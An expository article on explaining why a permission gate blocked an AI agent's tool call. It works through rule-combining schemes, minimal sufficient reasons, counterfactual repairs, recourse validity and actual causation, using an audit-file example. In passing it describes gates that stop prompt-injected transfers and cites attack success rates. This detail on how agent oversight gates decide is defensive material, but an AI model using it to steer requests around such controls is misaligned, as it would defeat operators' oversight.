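# Causal and counterfactual explanations of why an AI agent's action was blocked

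## How an agent's action is blocked, and what an explanation must answer

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other systems by calling tools. It can send files, issue refunds or change a database by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives a value for each argument. An organisation that runs agents can put a gate between them and their tools, a component that allows or denies each tool call before it takes effect. When the gate denies a call, someone usually wants to know why. The operator, the person or team that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does, has to judge whether the gate did what it should. The requester, the person (or agent acting for a person) whose request the gate denied, mostly wants to know how to get it allowed.

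A causal explanation of the denial identifies the facts that caused it. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if a specified fact had been different. For example, the gate would have released the file if there had been a signed approval. Researchers developed both kinds largely for other decisions, including loan refusals, denials of access to documents and robots' plans, and few have studied the blocked actions of AI agents directly. Much of this work is still relevant to agents because many gates apply written rules, and anyone who has the rules can rerun them on changed facts.

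### From the proposal to the refusal

Suppose a company's agent is helping with an audit. It proposes to send a file of 5,000 rows of personal data to an outside auditor, and nobody has signed an approval. The gate applies the company's policy, that is, its written rules together with a way of combining them. Rule 1 forbids sending personal data to outside addresses. Rule 2 forbids sending more than 1,000 rows without signed approval. A general permit covers all other sending. The outcome depends on four facts, each of which could have had one other value:

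| Fact | In this request | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | outside | inside |
| Data | personal | anonymised |
| Rows | 5,000 | 500 |
| Approval | none | signed |

A tool call starts as text that the model writes, such as a request to send a file to an address. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a blocking hook, in which the software around the model pauses, passes the proposed call to a gate, and runs the tool only if the gate allows it. Because the hook is in that software and not in the model, an attacker who gets the model to request a harmful transfer must still get the request past the gate. The gate blocks only what its rules forbid. In Uchibeke's own trial, attackers succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one, but these are a vendor's figures about its own design.

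A gate is often a series of checks, and a call can fail at any of them. Uchibeke's algorithm first checks the agent's credential, then whether the credential covers this kind of action, then whether any policy for the action exists, and only later the rules inside that policy. So the auditor's file could fail because the agent's credential had lapsed, before any rule about personal data was checked. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude models, lists six stages: the developer's own hooks, deny rules, ask rules, a general permission mode, allow rules, and a callback that lets the developer's program decide any remaining calls.

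Some systems have a third outcome between allowing an action and denying it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design that sends lawful but consequential actions to a person for review. *Agentao* (2026) has a similar outcome called "prompt". The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) scans the code an agent has written and pauses for approval if it finds a sensitive tool.

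Designs differ more over where the refusal goes. *Sapien* (2026) returns it to the agent so that the agent can correct itself, on the grounds that asking the user each time shifts the work of enforcement onto a human. When a person refuses an action in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they can add a comment, which the software passes to the model as the reason for the denial, according to Anthropic's documentation. Uchibeke's gate returns a reason code, such as one for an exceeded limit, along with a readable sentence. The agent is therefore often the first reader of an explanation, and a person sees it later or in the agent's retelling.

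### What a gate takes into account

An explanation can cite only facts that the gate had, so it matters what those are. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the most general account. They write each policy as a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity (with its registered purpose, owner and risk class), P is the path, meaning the steps the agent has taken so far, s is the proposed action, and Σ is the state of the organisation, for instance which agents have touched which categories of data. The output is the probability that taking the action would violate that policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that looks only at who is asking and what type of action it is, and returns 0 or 1.

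They argue for the wider set of inputs on the grounds that the violations organisations care about often depend on a sequence of actions. Reading a customer database is harmless, and so is sending an email, but reading the database and then sending an email may be a leak. For the auditor's file, the destination is an argument of the call, but whether anyone signed an approval is a fact about the path, and the data's sensitivity may be a label in the organisation's records. An explanation drawn only from the text of the call would miss the approval and the sensitivity. A gate that checked each call separately would also pass five anonymised files of 1,000 rows each, although Rule 2 stops a single file of 5,000.

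Kaptein and colleagues then combine the policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The paper interprets v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, which is correct if the violations are independent of each other. Depending on v, the gate passes the action, steers it (by adding a hint to the agent's context or asking a person), or blocks it and ends the task. If five policies each return 0.2, then v = 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, so a gate that blocks above 0.5 would stop the action even though every individual score is well below that threshold. Such a block is hard to explain because no single rule accounts for it, and the paper lists this as an open problem. It should be rare, though, because according to the paper most policies in practice should return 0 or 1, and v is 1 whenever any policy returns 1. The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports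 no experiments. In the one implementation it describes, from the company Kyvvu, the scores indicate severity and have not yet been calibrated as probabilities.

Other designs give the gate more information. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) includes the stated purpose, the time, and evidence such as an approved change record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds the origin of the instruction, such as whether it came from the person the agent works for or from a web page the agent read. A requester may not know that the gate receives this information, let alone that it affected the decision.

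Gates also differ in how they turn these inputs into a decision. Some apply written rules. Others use a trained classifier, such as Safiron, cited by Uchibeke, which was trained on synthetic examples of risky behaviour to screen an agent's plans. Others use a language model, as Google's agent toolkit does with a small Gemini model as a screening layer. Mixtures are common. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier model reviews actions such as shell commands, while the operator's deny rules still apply. In *Sapien*, a language model writes a policy for the task before the agent starts, and an enforcer then checks every call against it, so the gate can cite a rule even though no person wrote one.

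Kaptein and colleagues want policies to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same output and an auditor can reproduce the decision. Counterfactual explanation also depends on determinism. If the same call might get a different answer on a second try, "with a signature the gate would have allowed it" is at best a statement of probability. Explaining gates that are themselves models requires other methods.

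### How the rules combine

Two rules match the auditor's file, and the gate's decision depends on how the policy combines them. Under deny-overrides, a request is allowed only if at least one permit matches it and no prohibition does. Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), works this way. It denies a request if any "forbid" rule matches, even if a "permit" rule also matches, and it denies a request that matches no rule, which is called default deny. The order of the rules does not affect the result, a property that AWS reports having proved with automated reasoning.

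A violation-any system rejects a request if any violation rule matches, and no permit has to match for the request to succeed. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of Gatekeeper, a tool that admits or rejects workloads on computing clusters. A first-match system, the usual kind in firewalls, reads the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. Claude Code uses a variant that checks all deny rules, then all ask rules, then all allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides any allow rule, however specific.

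| Combination | The gate denies when | If no rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides with default deny | any prohibition matches, or no permit does | deny |
| Violation-any | any violation rule matches | allow |
| First-match | the first applicable rule is a denial | depends on the default |
| Deny over review over allow | any denial matches | review |

The bottom row shows the scheme of Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, who send unknown actions to a person because they don't want to allow them unchecked or refuse every new kind of request.

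All four schemes deny the auditor's file when the prohibitions are placed ahead of the permit. Such agreement is fairly common. *Formalizing Semantic Differences Between Combining Algorithms in XACML 3.0 Policies* (2015), on a standard language for access rules, shows that different combining methods can be equivalent for a given policy. But gates that reach the same decision can still record it differently. Cedar returns the "determining policies" with its decision, which here would be both Rule 1 and Rule 2. Uchibeke's algorithm checks the rules in order and stops at the first violation, so it would record only the code for Rule 1. If the two rules were swapped, the same request would return the code for Rule 2. A requester who fixes the problem named in that code can't tell from it that the other rule will still block the request.

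Default deny leaves the least information about why an action was blocked. When Cedar denies an action because no permit matches, its list of determining policies is empty. The explanation is that nobody wrote a rule allowing the action. Cedar's guide to policy construction calls this an implicit deny, and calls a denial caused by a matching prohibition an explicit deny. An operator can fix an implicit deny by adding a permit, but a new permit does not override a prohibition.

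### Three questions about one denial

Someone who asks "Why was the file blocked?" may want to know which rule blocked it, what facts led to the block, or how to get it allowed. A good answer to one of these questions may be useless as an answer to another.

*Which rule fired?* The gate records this. For the auditor's file, the full answer is Rules 1 and 2. That is very useful to an operator who wrote the rules, but a requester who has never read them learns little from it.

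*Which facts caused the denial?* This answer is about the request. The outside destination and the personal data together triggered Rule 1, and the row count and the missing approval together triggered Rule 2. Either pair was enough to block the action without the other. This is called overdetermination, and it makes the everyday notion of "the cause" hard to apply.

*What would have had to differ?* Anonymising the data and getting a signature would have allowed the action. A signature alone would not have been enough, because Rule 1 applies with or without one. Changing the destination and cutting the file to 500 rows would also have worked, but the auditor would then have received nothing.

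Arunkumar V describes a case from American public housing in which the last two questions have different answers. A family applies with assets above the legal limit and also owns a home fit to live in, and either fact alone bars admission. A language model, given the rules and the application, explained that the assets were too high. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but a family that reduced its assets and applied again would be refused again because of the home. Arunkumar V tested access-control and benefit rules, not agents' tool calls, but the same problem arises whenever two prohibitions apply and each is enough to deny the request, as is the case with the auditor's request.

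Among systems built for agents, *VeriWeave Govern* comes closest to explaining what would have had to differ for the decision to change. It issues "counterfactual certificates", which list changes to the request that would alter the decision. Each change is checked by rerunning the decision function that made the original ruling. In the paper's example, an allowed action is sent to review if its supporting evidence is missing, and denied if the destination is external and the data is secret. The example is synthetic and starts from an allowed action, so it shows an operator what would stop an allowed action more than it shows a requester how to get a blocked one allowed.

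### The "rather than" in every "why"

Psychologists and philosophers noticed long ago that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else. The psychologist Denis Hilton, quoted in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026), wrote that "Every why question thus has an implicit rather than built into it." Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and put this first among his findings. The alternative is called the foil. For a blocked action, the obvious foil is that the gate allows it.

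Naming the foil reduces what an explanation has to mention. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a bird a crow. An explanation of why it chose crow rather than magpie should cite the magpie's white colouring, which the crow lacks, and omit the beak and feathers, which both birds have. The philosopher Peter Lipton made this a rule, the Difference Condition, which says that an explanation should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative.

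At first sight, contrastive questions help less with a gate than with birds. The philosopher Dennis Temple argued that they are not a special kind of question, because "why P rather than Q?" is only a wordy form of "why P and not Q?". Lipton answered that nobody who asks the question wants a full account of both P and not-Q. But when a gate can only allow or deny, "denied and not allowed" means the same as "denied", so Temple's objection has some force. The foil rules out none of the four facts about the auditor's file, so it doesn't help the explainer choose which to mention.

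But the questioner usually has something more specific in mind. Miller separates "why P rather than Q?", where Q never happened, from "why P but Q?", where Q happened on another occasion. An operator might ask why the gate blocked this file when it let one through to the same auditor last week. Suppose last week's file held 500 rows of anonymised data and was also unsigned. The destination and the approval status were the same both times, so the explanation needs to mention only the data and the row count. It is short, and in this case it also describes a change that would work. If the gate can also send files for review, the operator might instead ask why it denied the file outright rather than sending it to a person.

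*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) observes that contrastive and counterfactual explanations are easily confused. A contrastive explanation gives the difference between two outcomes, while a counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have led to another outcome. Merhout and Inclezan use one to produce the other. Their program explains a nurse-scheduling agent's choice by forcing the alternative and checking which policies it would break. However, this explains only the agent's own choice, not why a gate blocked its action.

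### Interventions and counterfactuals

To say what a change would have done, one needs a model of how the facts produce the decision. Structural causal models provide it. Such a model has two sorts of variable. The values of exogenous variables come from outside the model; each endogenous variable has an equation that sets it from the others. For the auditor's file the four facts are exogenous, and a single equation suffices:

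Denied = (outside AND personal) OR (over 1,000 rows AND unsigned)

The first bracket is Rule 1 and the second is Rule 2. The general permit has no bracket because it covers everything that neither rule forbids.

An intervention, usually written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Under do(approval = signed), the second bracketed condition becomes false. The first is still true because the file still holds personal data bound for an outside address, so the gate still denies the action.

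Intervening is different from looking up what tends to happen. Suppose the clerk who signs approvals always strips out the names before signing. Those files satisfy Rule 1 because the names are gone, not because the files are signed. Someone who reads the gate's log will see that signed files go through, and might reasonably conclude that the signature is what gets them through. The equation correctly predicts that signing a file that still contains names will not satisfy Rule 1.

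A counterfactual applies an intervention to one particular case. To evaluate it, we keep everything else that was true of the request, change the stated fact, and work out the decision again. Miller's account assumes that the explainer knows the causal model. In much of science that would be a strong assumption, because researchers have to estimate the equations from data. A gate that applies written rules is an unusually easy case, because the policy itself is the equation and the answer is exact.

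The model does describe the gate exactly. In the auditor's case, the four facts don't affect one another, so changing one leaves the other three unchanged. In real requests, one fact can affect another. An agent may anonymise a customer file by combining customers, which could turn 5,000 rows of people into 500 rows of postcode totals. That single change would also have shrunk the file, satisfying both rules at once. A model that covers this agent needs another equation that sets the row count from what the agent did to the data before it asked to send anything.

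## Working out every reason for a denial from the rules

The equation for the auditor's file was

Denied = (outside AND personal) OR (over 1,000 rows AND unsigned)

With this equation, an operator can list every combination of facts that forced the denial and every combination of changes that would have reversed it, rather than just trying one change at a time. The methods come from formal logic. Researchers first used them to diagnose faults and later to explain machine-learning models. They also apply to a gate with written rules because such a gate, too, is a fixed function from facts to a decision. The four facts can again vary independently.

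### Facts that force a denial

A set of facts about a denied request is sufficient if the gate denies every possible request that shares those facts. Four facts with two values each give 16 possible requests, so we can check this by hand. Four of the 16 have an outside destination and personal data, and the gate denies all four, so {destination, data} is sufficient. {Data} alone is not sufficient, because the gate lets 500 rows of personal data go to an inside address. {Destination, rows} is not sufficient either, because with a signature the gate would let 5,000 anonymised rows go to the auditor.

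Adding facts to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, since it only narrows the range of requests we have to check. All four facts together are therefore sufficient, but the full set of facts is sufficient for any denial, so it doesn't help explain this one. The useful sets are those that stop being sufficient if we remove any one fact. These are minimal sufficient reasons, which some papers call abductive explanations or prime implicants. The auditor's file has exactly two, {destination, data} and {rows, approval}. A minimal set contains no superfluous facts, but it isn't necessarily the shortest sufficient set, because one denial can have minimal reasons of different lengths.

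A reason is a set of facts about the request and need not correspond to any single rule, although here the reasons match the two rules. Suppose one rule blocks unsigned transfers at night, and another blocks signed transfers at night because nobody is on duty to check the signature. The time alone is then enough to block a transfer, even though each rule also mentions the signature.

Minimality matters most when a request has facts that look suspicious but had no effect. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) presents GlassGate, a synthetic gate for agents' tool calls. GlassGate uses ten facts about each request and checks eight blocking rules in order before a final rule that allows everything else. In one case, an agent tries to email credentials to a public domain. The message also contains personal data, the session has no authentication and two earlier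 violations, and the declared intent is destructive. The only minimal sufficient reason for the block consists of the tool, the destination and the credentials. The other facts are irrelevant because every GlassGate rule about them also requires a fact that this request lacks. Blocked requests in GlassGate have 3.55 such distractors on average, so an explanation that listed every alarming fact would often be mostly wrong.

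### Changes that reverse a denial

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts whose change can reverse the decision while everything else stays as it was. No single change gets the auditor's file through, but four pairs of changes do:

- destination and rows
- destination and approval
- data and rows
- data and approval

Each pair takes one fact from each of the two reasons. A set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection is called a hitting set of that collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the contrastive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its minimal sufficient reasons, and that the same holds with the two swapped. Their proof rests on a theorem about diagnosis that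 Raymond Reiter published in 1987.

1. Suppose we may change the facts in a set T and must keep all the others. We can reverse the denial exactly when the kept facts are not sufficient, because "not sufficient" means that some allowed request agrees with the actual one on those facts.
2. The kept facts are sufficient exactly when they include a whole minimal sufficient reason, that is, when some reason has no member in T.
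3. So changing T can reverse the denial exactly when T has a member in every reason. The minimal sets of this kind are the minimal hitting sets of the reasons.

For the other direction, a set of facts S forces the denial exactly when no change to the facts outside S can reverse the denial. This means that no contrastive explanation lies wholly outside S, so S contains at least one fact from each of them. In the example, {destination, data} shares a fact with each of the four pairs, but neither {destination} nor {data} alone does.

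A full list of either the reasons or the repairs is therefore enough to compute the other. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that a fact belongs to some reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation, so the distractors in the GlassGate email are irrelevant to both the reason and the advice. Ignatiev and colleagues add that changing one fact is enough exactly when that fact appears in every reason. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves the same duality for inputs with some values missing, which is useful because logs are sometimes incomplete.

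According to Ignatiev and colleagues, the duality covers the question "why this outcome and not some other?", but not questions about one particular alternative out of several. This matters when a gate can also send files to a person for review, because a change that reverses the denial may lead only to a review. To find out what would get the file allowed, the operator can treat "denied" and "sent for review" as a single outcome, "not allowed", and work out the reasons for that.

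### Holding the request's purpose fixed

Two of the four pairs change the destination, so the gate lets the file through, but the file doesn't go to the auditor. Arunkumar V deals with this by marking some facts as goal features, which define what the requester is asking for. To find the goal-fixed reasons, we delete the goal features from each minimal sufficient reason, then discard any resulting set that contains another. With the destination as the goal, the reasons for blocking the file's transfer to the auditor become {data} and {rows, approval}. The two remaining repairs are to anonymise the data and cut the rows, or to anonymise the data and get a signature.

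The result depends on what counts as the goal. If the auditor also needs all 5,000 rows, the row count becomes a goal feature and the reasons shrink to {data} and {approval}, so the only repair is to anonymise the file and have someone approve it. If the auditor needs the personal data itself, the destination and the data are both goal features, and together they force the denial, so no change can help unless the requester asks for something else.

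An explanation that cites only one rule is therefore true, but it doesn't tell the requester enough to get the auditor's file unblocked. If a requester who keeps the same address is told only about Rule 1, they will anonymise the data, and Rule 2 will still block the file. If they are told only about Rule 2, Rule 1 will still block it.

Arunkumar V calls the property they lack recourse validity. Let C be the facts that an explanation cites, and let Δ be those facts without the goal features. The explanation is recourse-valid if the gate would allow some request that differs from the actual one only in Δ. By the hitting-set argument, this holds exactly when Δ has a member in every goal-fixed reason. For the explanation that cites Rule 1, C is {destination, data} and Δ is {data}. It is not recourse-valid, because Δ has no member in {rows, approval}. An explanation that cites the personal data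 and the missing signature is recourse-valid, even though it leaves out the row count and gives neither rule in full.

An explanation that cites one goal-fixed reason therefore works only if that reason shares at least one fact with each of the others. When the reasons share no facts, as with the auditor's file, any explanation that cites only one of them fails. An operator can check the policy for this before anyone writes an explanation.

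Arunkumar V devised the measure to score explanations written by language models, but it applies to explanations from any source. It is lenient because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would get the action allowed, even if it doesn't tell the requester what to change them to. An explanation that cites every changeable fact therefore passes whenever such a change exists, so Arunkumar V also reports the share of cited facts that belong to at least one reason for the denial. The measure also doesn't account for how much of a burden a change would be for the requester.

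### Missing permits and incomplete traces

Under default deny, the lack of a matching permit can add reasons for a denial. Suppose the company narrows the general permit to agents registered for audit work, and this agent is registered for customer support. The denial now has a third minimal sufficient reason, {registration}, and every repair has to include it. Cedar's list of determining policies would still contain only Rules 1 and 2, because those prohibitions matched. A requester could change the request so that neither rule matched and then get a second denial with an empty list.

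If the policy has several permits, a request is without a permit only when it fails all of them, so the reason must include at least one unmet condition from each. Suppose a second permit covers any file that a manager has requested, and no manager has requested this one. The third reason becomes {registration, manager's request}, and changing either fact removes it. Extra prohibitions therefore tend to give a denial more reasons, while extra permits tend to make the reasons longer and offer more ways to repair them. The pattern is reversed in GlassGate, where one matching rule is enough to block a call, so the minimal reasons for a block contain two or three facts. An allowed call must avoid all eight blocking rules, so the minimal reasons for allowing it contain three to six.

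An engine's own trace does not reliably show every reason for a denial, particularly under first-match, which would record only Rule 1 for the auditor's file. Arunkumar V drew 100 GlassGate blocks that each had at least two reasons. The same rule fired first in 45 of them, and two of the eight blocking rules, including the one that stops writes to unknown domains, never fired first. An operator reading the log of these blocks would never see either of those two rules, even where it would have blocked the call by itself.

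Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example of a reason that is hard to see even with the rules at hand. A decision list is a set of first-match rules. In gate terms, theirs works like this:

- Deny if facts 1 and 2 both hold.
- Otherwise, allow unless fact 3 holds.
- Otherwise, deny.

When all three facts hold, the first rule fires, so {1, 2} is a reason for the denial. {3} is also a reason, but finding it requires working through rules that did not fire. If the first rule had not matched, fact 3 would have stopped the second rule from allowing the request, and the default would have denied it.

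A trace can also include facts that aren't needed to explain the denial. Another of their examples is a decision list for a function with the same logical form as the auditor's equation. In the auditor's terms, suppose a request would send 5,000 anonymised rows to an outside address without a signature. The rule in their list that denies this request tests all four facts, although the row count and the missing signature are enough to force the denial. If the requester's explanation were copied from that rule, it would list anonymisation as one of the reasons the gate blocked the file.

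### Algorithms and their cost

For a small policy, the simplest method is to run the gate on every possible request and check sets of facts against the results. GlassGate has 124,416 possible requests, and Arunkumar and colleagues can list every minimal sufficient reason for every decision it makes. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) cites polynomial-time algorithms for finding explanations when the decision function is given as a complete table. But the table grows exponentially with the number of facts, and thirty yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion rows.

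The deletion algorithm finds one reason without testing every set. It starts with all the facts and tries removing each in turn, leaving a fact out if the remaining ones still force the denial. Suppose it takes the facts about the auditor's file in the order destination, data, rows, approval. It can drop the destination and then the data, because Rule 2 still forces the denial. It has to keep the row count, because a missing signature alone doesn't force a denial, and it has to keep the approval as well, so it returns {rows, approval}. If it had started with the row count and the approval, it would have returned {destination, data}. The algorithm needs only one check per fact, or ten for GlassGate, but it returns only one reason, and which one depends on the order. Fixing only that reason would leave the auditor's file blocked, because the other reason would still force the denial.

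For larger policies, a solver can do each check without listing the requests. A SAT solver searches for values that make a logical formula true, and an SMT solver does the same for formulas that include arithmetic, such as a limit of 1,000 rows. To check whether a set of facts is sufficient for the denial, the solver searches for an allowed request that keeps those facts. The set is sufficient if no such request exists. Otherwise, the solver returns one, and its differences from the actual request include a contrastive explanation.

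Ignatiev and colleagues use these answers to list all the explanations of both kinds. At each step their algorithm proposes a minimal set that hits every contrastive explanation found so far and contains no reason already found. If the solver confirms that the set is sufficient, it is a new reason. If not, the algorithm trims the solver's counterexample down to a new contrastive explanation. On the auditor's file with no goal fixed, a run could go as follows:

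| Proposed set | Sufficient? | What the algorithm learns |
|---|---|---|
| none of the facts | no | changing data and approval reverses the denial |
| data | no | changing destination and approval reverses it |
| approval | no | changing data and rows reverses it |
| rows, approval | yes | a reason |
| destination, data | yes | a reason |
| data, approval | no | changing destination and rows reverses it |

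Every set that hits all four pairs now contains one of the two reasons, so the search ends. The search took six proposals, one for each reason and each contrastive explanation, plus the solver calls for trimming.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that finding even one minimal sufficient reason for a decision list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. Decision trees are easier. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a polynomial-time method for computing all the contrastive explanations of a tree's decision. Finding a smallest hitting set is also NP-hard, though *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice. The list of minimal repairs can also be very long. A denial with ten separate two-fact reasons has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal repairs, so an operator may prefer to give the ten reasons.

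Finding one contrastive explanation takes fewer solver calls than finding one reason. With the method Ignatiev and colleagues use, the number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of facts, whereas with known methods for finding a reason it grows at least in proportion to the number of facts in the worst case. They also timed the listing of all the reasons and contrastive explanations on six datasets, including loans, reoffending and spam, with models that each combined many small decision trees. The average time per decision ranged from about 0.1 to 17 seconds across the datasets, and the slowest decision took 193 seconds. For decision lists, which are closer to a gate's written rules, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found a complete listing feasible in most cases. Neither paper reports times for an agent's gate, but an operator needs the list only after a denial, when a wait of several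 seconds is usually acceptable.

### Forcing the alternative in a logic program

Merhout and Inclezan, whose nurse-scheduling program explains its choices by forcing the alternative, look for one counterfactual case instead of every reason for a denial. They write policies in AOPL, a language for stating what an agent may and must do, and translate them into answer set programming, where the programmer states rules and a solver finds sets of facts that satisfy them. A policy can be strict or allow exceptions, and the programmer can state which of two conflicting policies takes priority.

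A schedule that violates one of these policies receives a penalty but is still allowed, unlike an action that violates a gate's prohibition. The solver looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty. Scheduling one nurse for a shift that needs three adds seven points, a base of five plus two for the shortfall. Ignoring a nurse's preferred shift adds three.

To explain a choice, the program turns the user's question into a constraint. Suppose the user asks why a nurse called Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February. The program adds a constraint that Howard must work that shift, solves again and checks the penalties in the new schedule. In that schedule another nurse, Yanni, works a night shift although she prefers days, and the program gives this as the explanation.

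The solver did not finish its search in Howard's case. The program waits five seconds for a new schedule and, if none arrives, uses the latest one it has. It still told the user that all possible schedules would violate policies, which an unfinished search can't establish, though it added that other schedules might violate different policies. In a survey of 12 people, five wanted more information about Howard's case, and three wanted more about a simpler case. One participant wrote that the explanation should include all the reasons for the decision. The survey is too small to support a general conclusion, but an explanation based on a single alternative schedule can leave out some of those reasons.

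One could adapt the method to a gate by requiring the solver to find an allowed request that keeps the goal features unchanged, and by penalizing each fact it alters. This would produce a repair with as few changes as possible. Merhout and Inclezan did not try this.

### How often one reason is enough

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V counted how often a single correct reason gives recourse in seven rule systems: two example policies for Cedar, two Gatekeeper templates for computing clusters, and three US federal eligibility rules, for food assistance (SNAP), student aid (Title IV) and public housing. Each is simplified to five to ten facts, few enough to check every combination, so the counts are exact for these simplified versions. For denials with two or more goal-fixed reasons, the last column gives the share in which no reason gives recourse when cited alone.

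| Rule system | Goal held fixed | Denials | With two or more goal-fixed reasons | No single reason gives recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar document sharing | action requested | 4,504 | 1,900 | 0.95 |
| Cedar GitHub example | action requested | 336 | 16 | 0.00 |
| Gatekeeper allowed repositories | none | 448 | 192 | 1.00 |
| Gatekeeper privileged containers | whether it is an update | 276 | 56 | 1.00 |
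| Food assistance | none | 3,108 | 2,176 | 0.95 |
| Student aid | aid programme | 3,428 | 3,246 | 0.998 |
| Public housing | none | 2,292 | 2,204 | 1.00 |

In six of the seven, when a denial has more than one reason, a requester who learns of only one almost always stays blocked. This happens in the eligibility rules because each disqualifying condition bars the applicant by itself, so the reasons for a denial share few or no facts.

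Cedar's GitHub policy is the exception because all the reasons for any one of these denials include the same fact about the user's role. By the duality, changing a fact that appears in every reason can reverse the denial by itself, so a suitable change of role gets the request allowed. Policies that grant access mainly through roles are likely to behave this way, since a user without the right role fails the same condition in many permits. However, only 16 of this policy's denials have two or more goal-fixed reasons, so the exception is based on few cases.

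The template for privileged containers shows how much the requester's goal matters. Each of its violations requires that the request is not an update, so every reason for a denial includes that fact, and turning the request into an update would always work. Someone who wants to create something new can't make that change. When the goal is held fixed, the reasons no longer include the shared fact, and the share of these denials in which no single reason helps is 1.00.

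Some denials have no remedy. Arunkumar V also held fixed the facts that an applicant cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship. Among eligibility denials with several goal-fixed reasons, no permitted change could then reverse 45% of those for food assistance, 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing. Listing every reason for a denial that cannot be reversed would not help the applicant get the same request approved.

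These figures give equal weight to every combination of facts, however unlikely, so they do not estimate how often real people receive useless explanations. The public housing version, for example, denies 2,292 of its 2,304 combinations. Arunkumar V also left out policies in which no denial had more than one reason, including a Cedar to-do-list example, so "six of seven" describes policies where the problem can arise. The paper is a preprint with one author, who chose which facts to treat as goals.

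The closest count for agents comes from GlassGate, where Arunkumar V found that 24,308 of 67,876 blocked combinations (36%) had more than one reason. In 70% of these cases, fixing a single correctly cited reason doesn't unblock the call. That 70% is lower than in most of the other systems because GlassGate's reasons often overlap. When a block has four or more reasons, the smallest repair changes 2.2 facts on average, compared with 4.5 in the seven ported systems. GlassGate is synthetic too, so its 36% reflects how its rules overlap rather than the calls that working agents make.

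## Which facts caused the block: but-for tests, actual causation and responsibility

An operator who has every reason and every repair for the auditor's file may still ask whether the personal data or the missing signature got it blocked. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) calls this a question of actual causation, which concerns one particular event rather than a general claim such as "large unsigned files get blocked". A good definition of actual causation has been hard to find, and the proposed definitions give different answers for the auditor's file.

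### The but-for test

The simplest test, which comes from law, is that an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened but for the act. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, describe this as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases and trace the idea to David Hume.

Anyone can run the but-for test on a gate by changing one fact and asking for the decision again. No single change makes the gate allow the auditor's file, so by that test no fact caused the denial.

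The but-for test fails here because the denial is overdetermined. Its two minimal sufficient reasons have no fact in common, so changing any one fact leaves at least one reason intact and the action still denied.

Lawyers can avoid this problem with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts a fact as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. All four facts pass, because each belongs to a minimal sufficient reason. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives a formal definition based on this test and conditions under which it agrees with the better-known definition Halpern developed with Judea Pearl.

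### Two versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but run it under a contingency, a supposition about the other variables in a structural causal model. Only endogenous variables can be causes in their definition. The four facts were exogenous in the earlier model, so each now needs an equation that copies its value from the request. A set of facts X = x is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

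- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** Under some permitted contingency, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The versions differ in the contingencies that AC2 permits. In the 2005 version, which Halpern and Pearl set out in *Causes and Explanations*, we split the endogenous variables into two groups. Z contains X and the variables through which X affects the outcome, and W contains the rest. We then need alternative values x′ and w′ such that

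(a) the outcome does not happen if X = x′ and W = w′, and

(b) the outcome still happens if X keeps its actual value and any of the variables in W take their values in w′, even if we also reset any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

To show that the personal data was a cause, suppose that the file had only 500 rows. The gate would then have allowed anonymised data, as (a) requires, and denied personal data, as (b) requires. The same supposition shows that the destination was a cause. To show that the row count and the missing signature were causes, suppose instead that the data was anonymised. Each of the four facts is therefore a cause by itself under the 2005 version.

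Condition (b) includes the words "any of the variables in W" because Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the original 2001 definition. If the same file were going to an inside address, only Rule 2 would deny it. The 2001 definition would still count the personal data as a cause, because we may suppose an outside address and 500 rows, and then the data decides whether the gate denies the file. The 2005 definition also requires us to test only one of these changes at a time. With 500 rows and the address left inside, the gate allows the file, so (b) fails and the personal data is not a cause.

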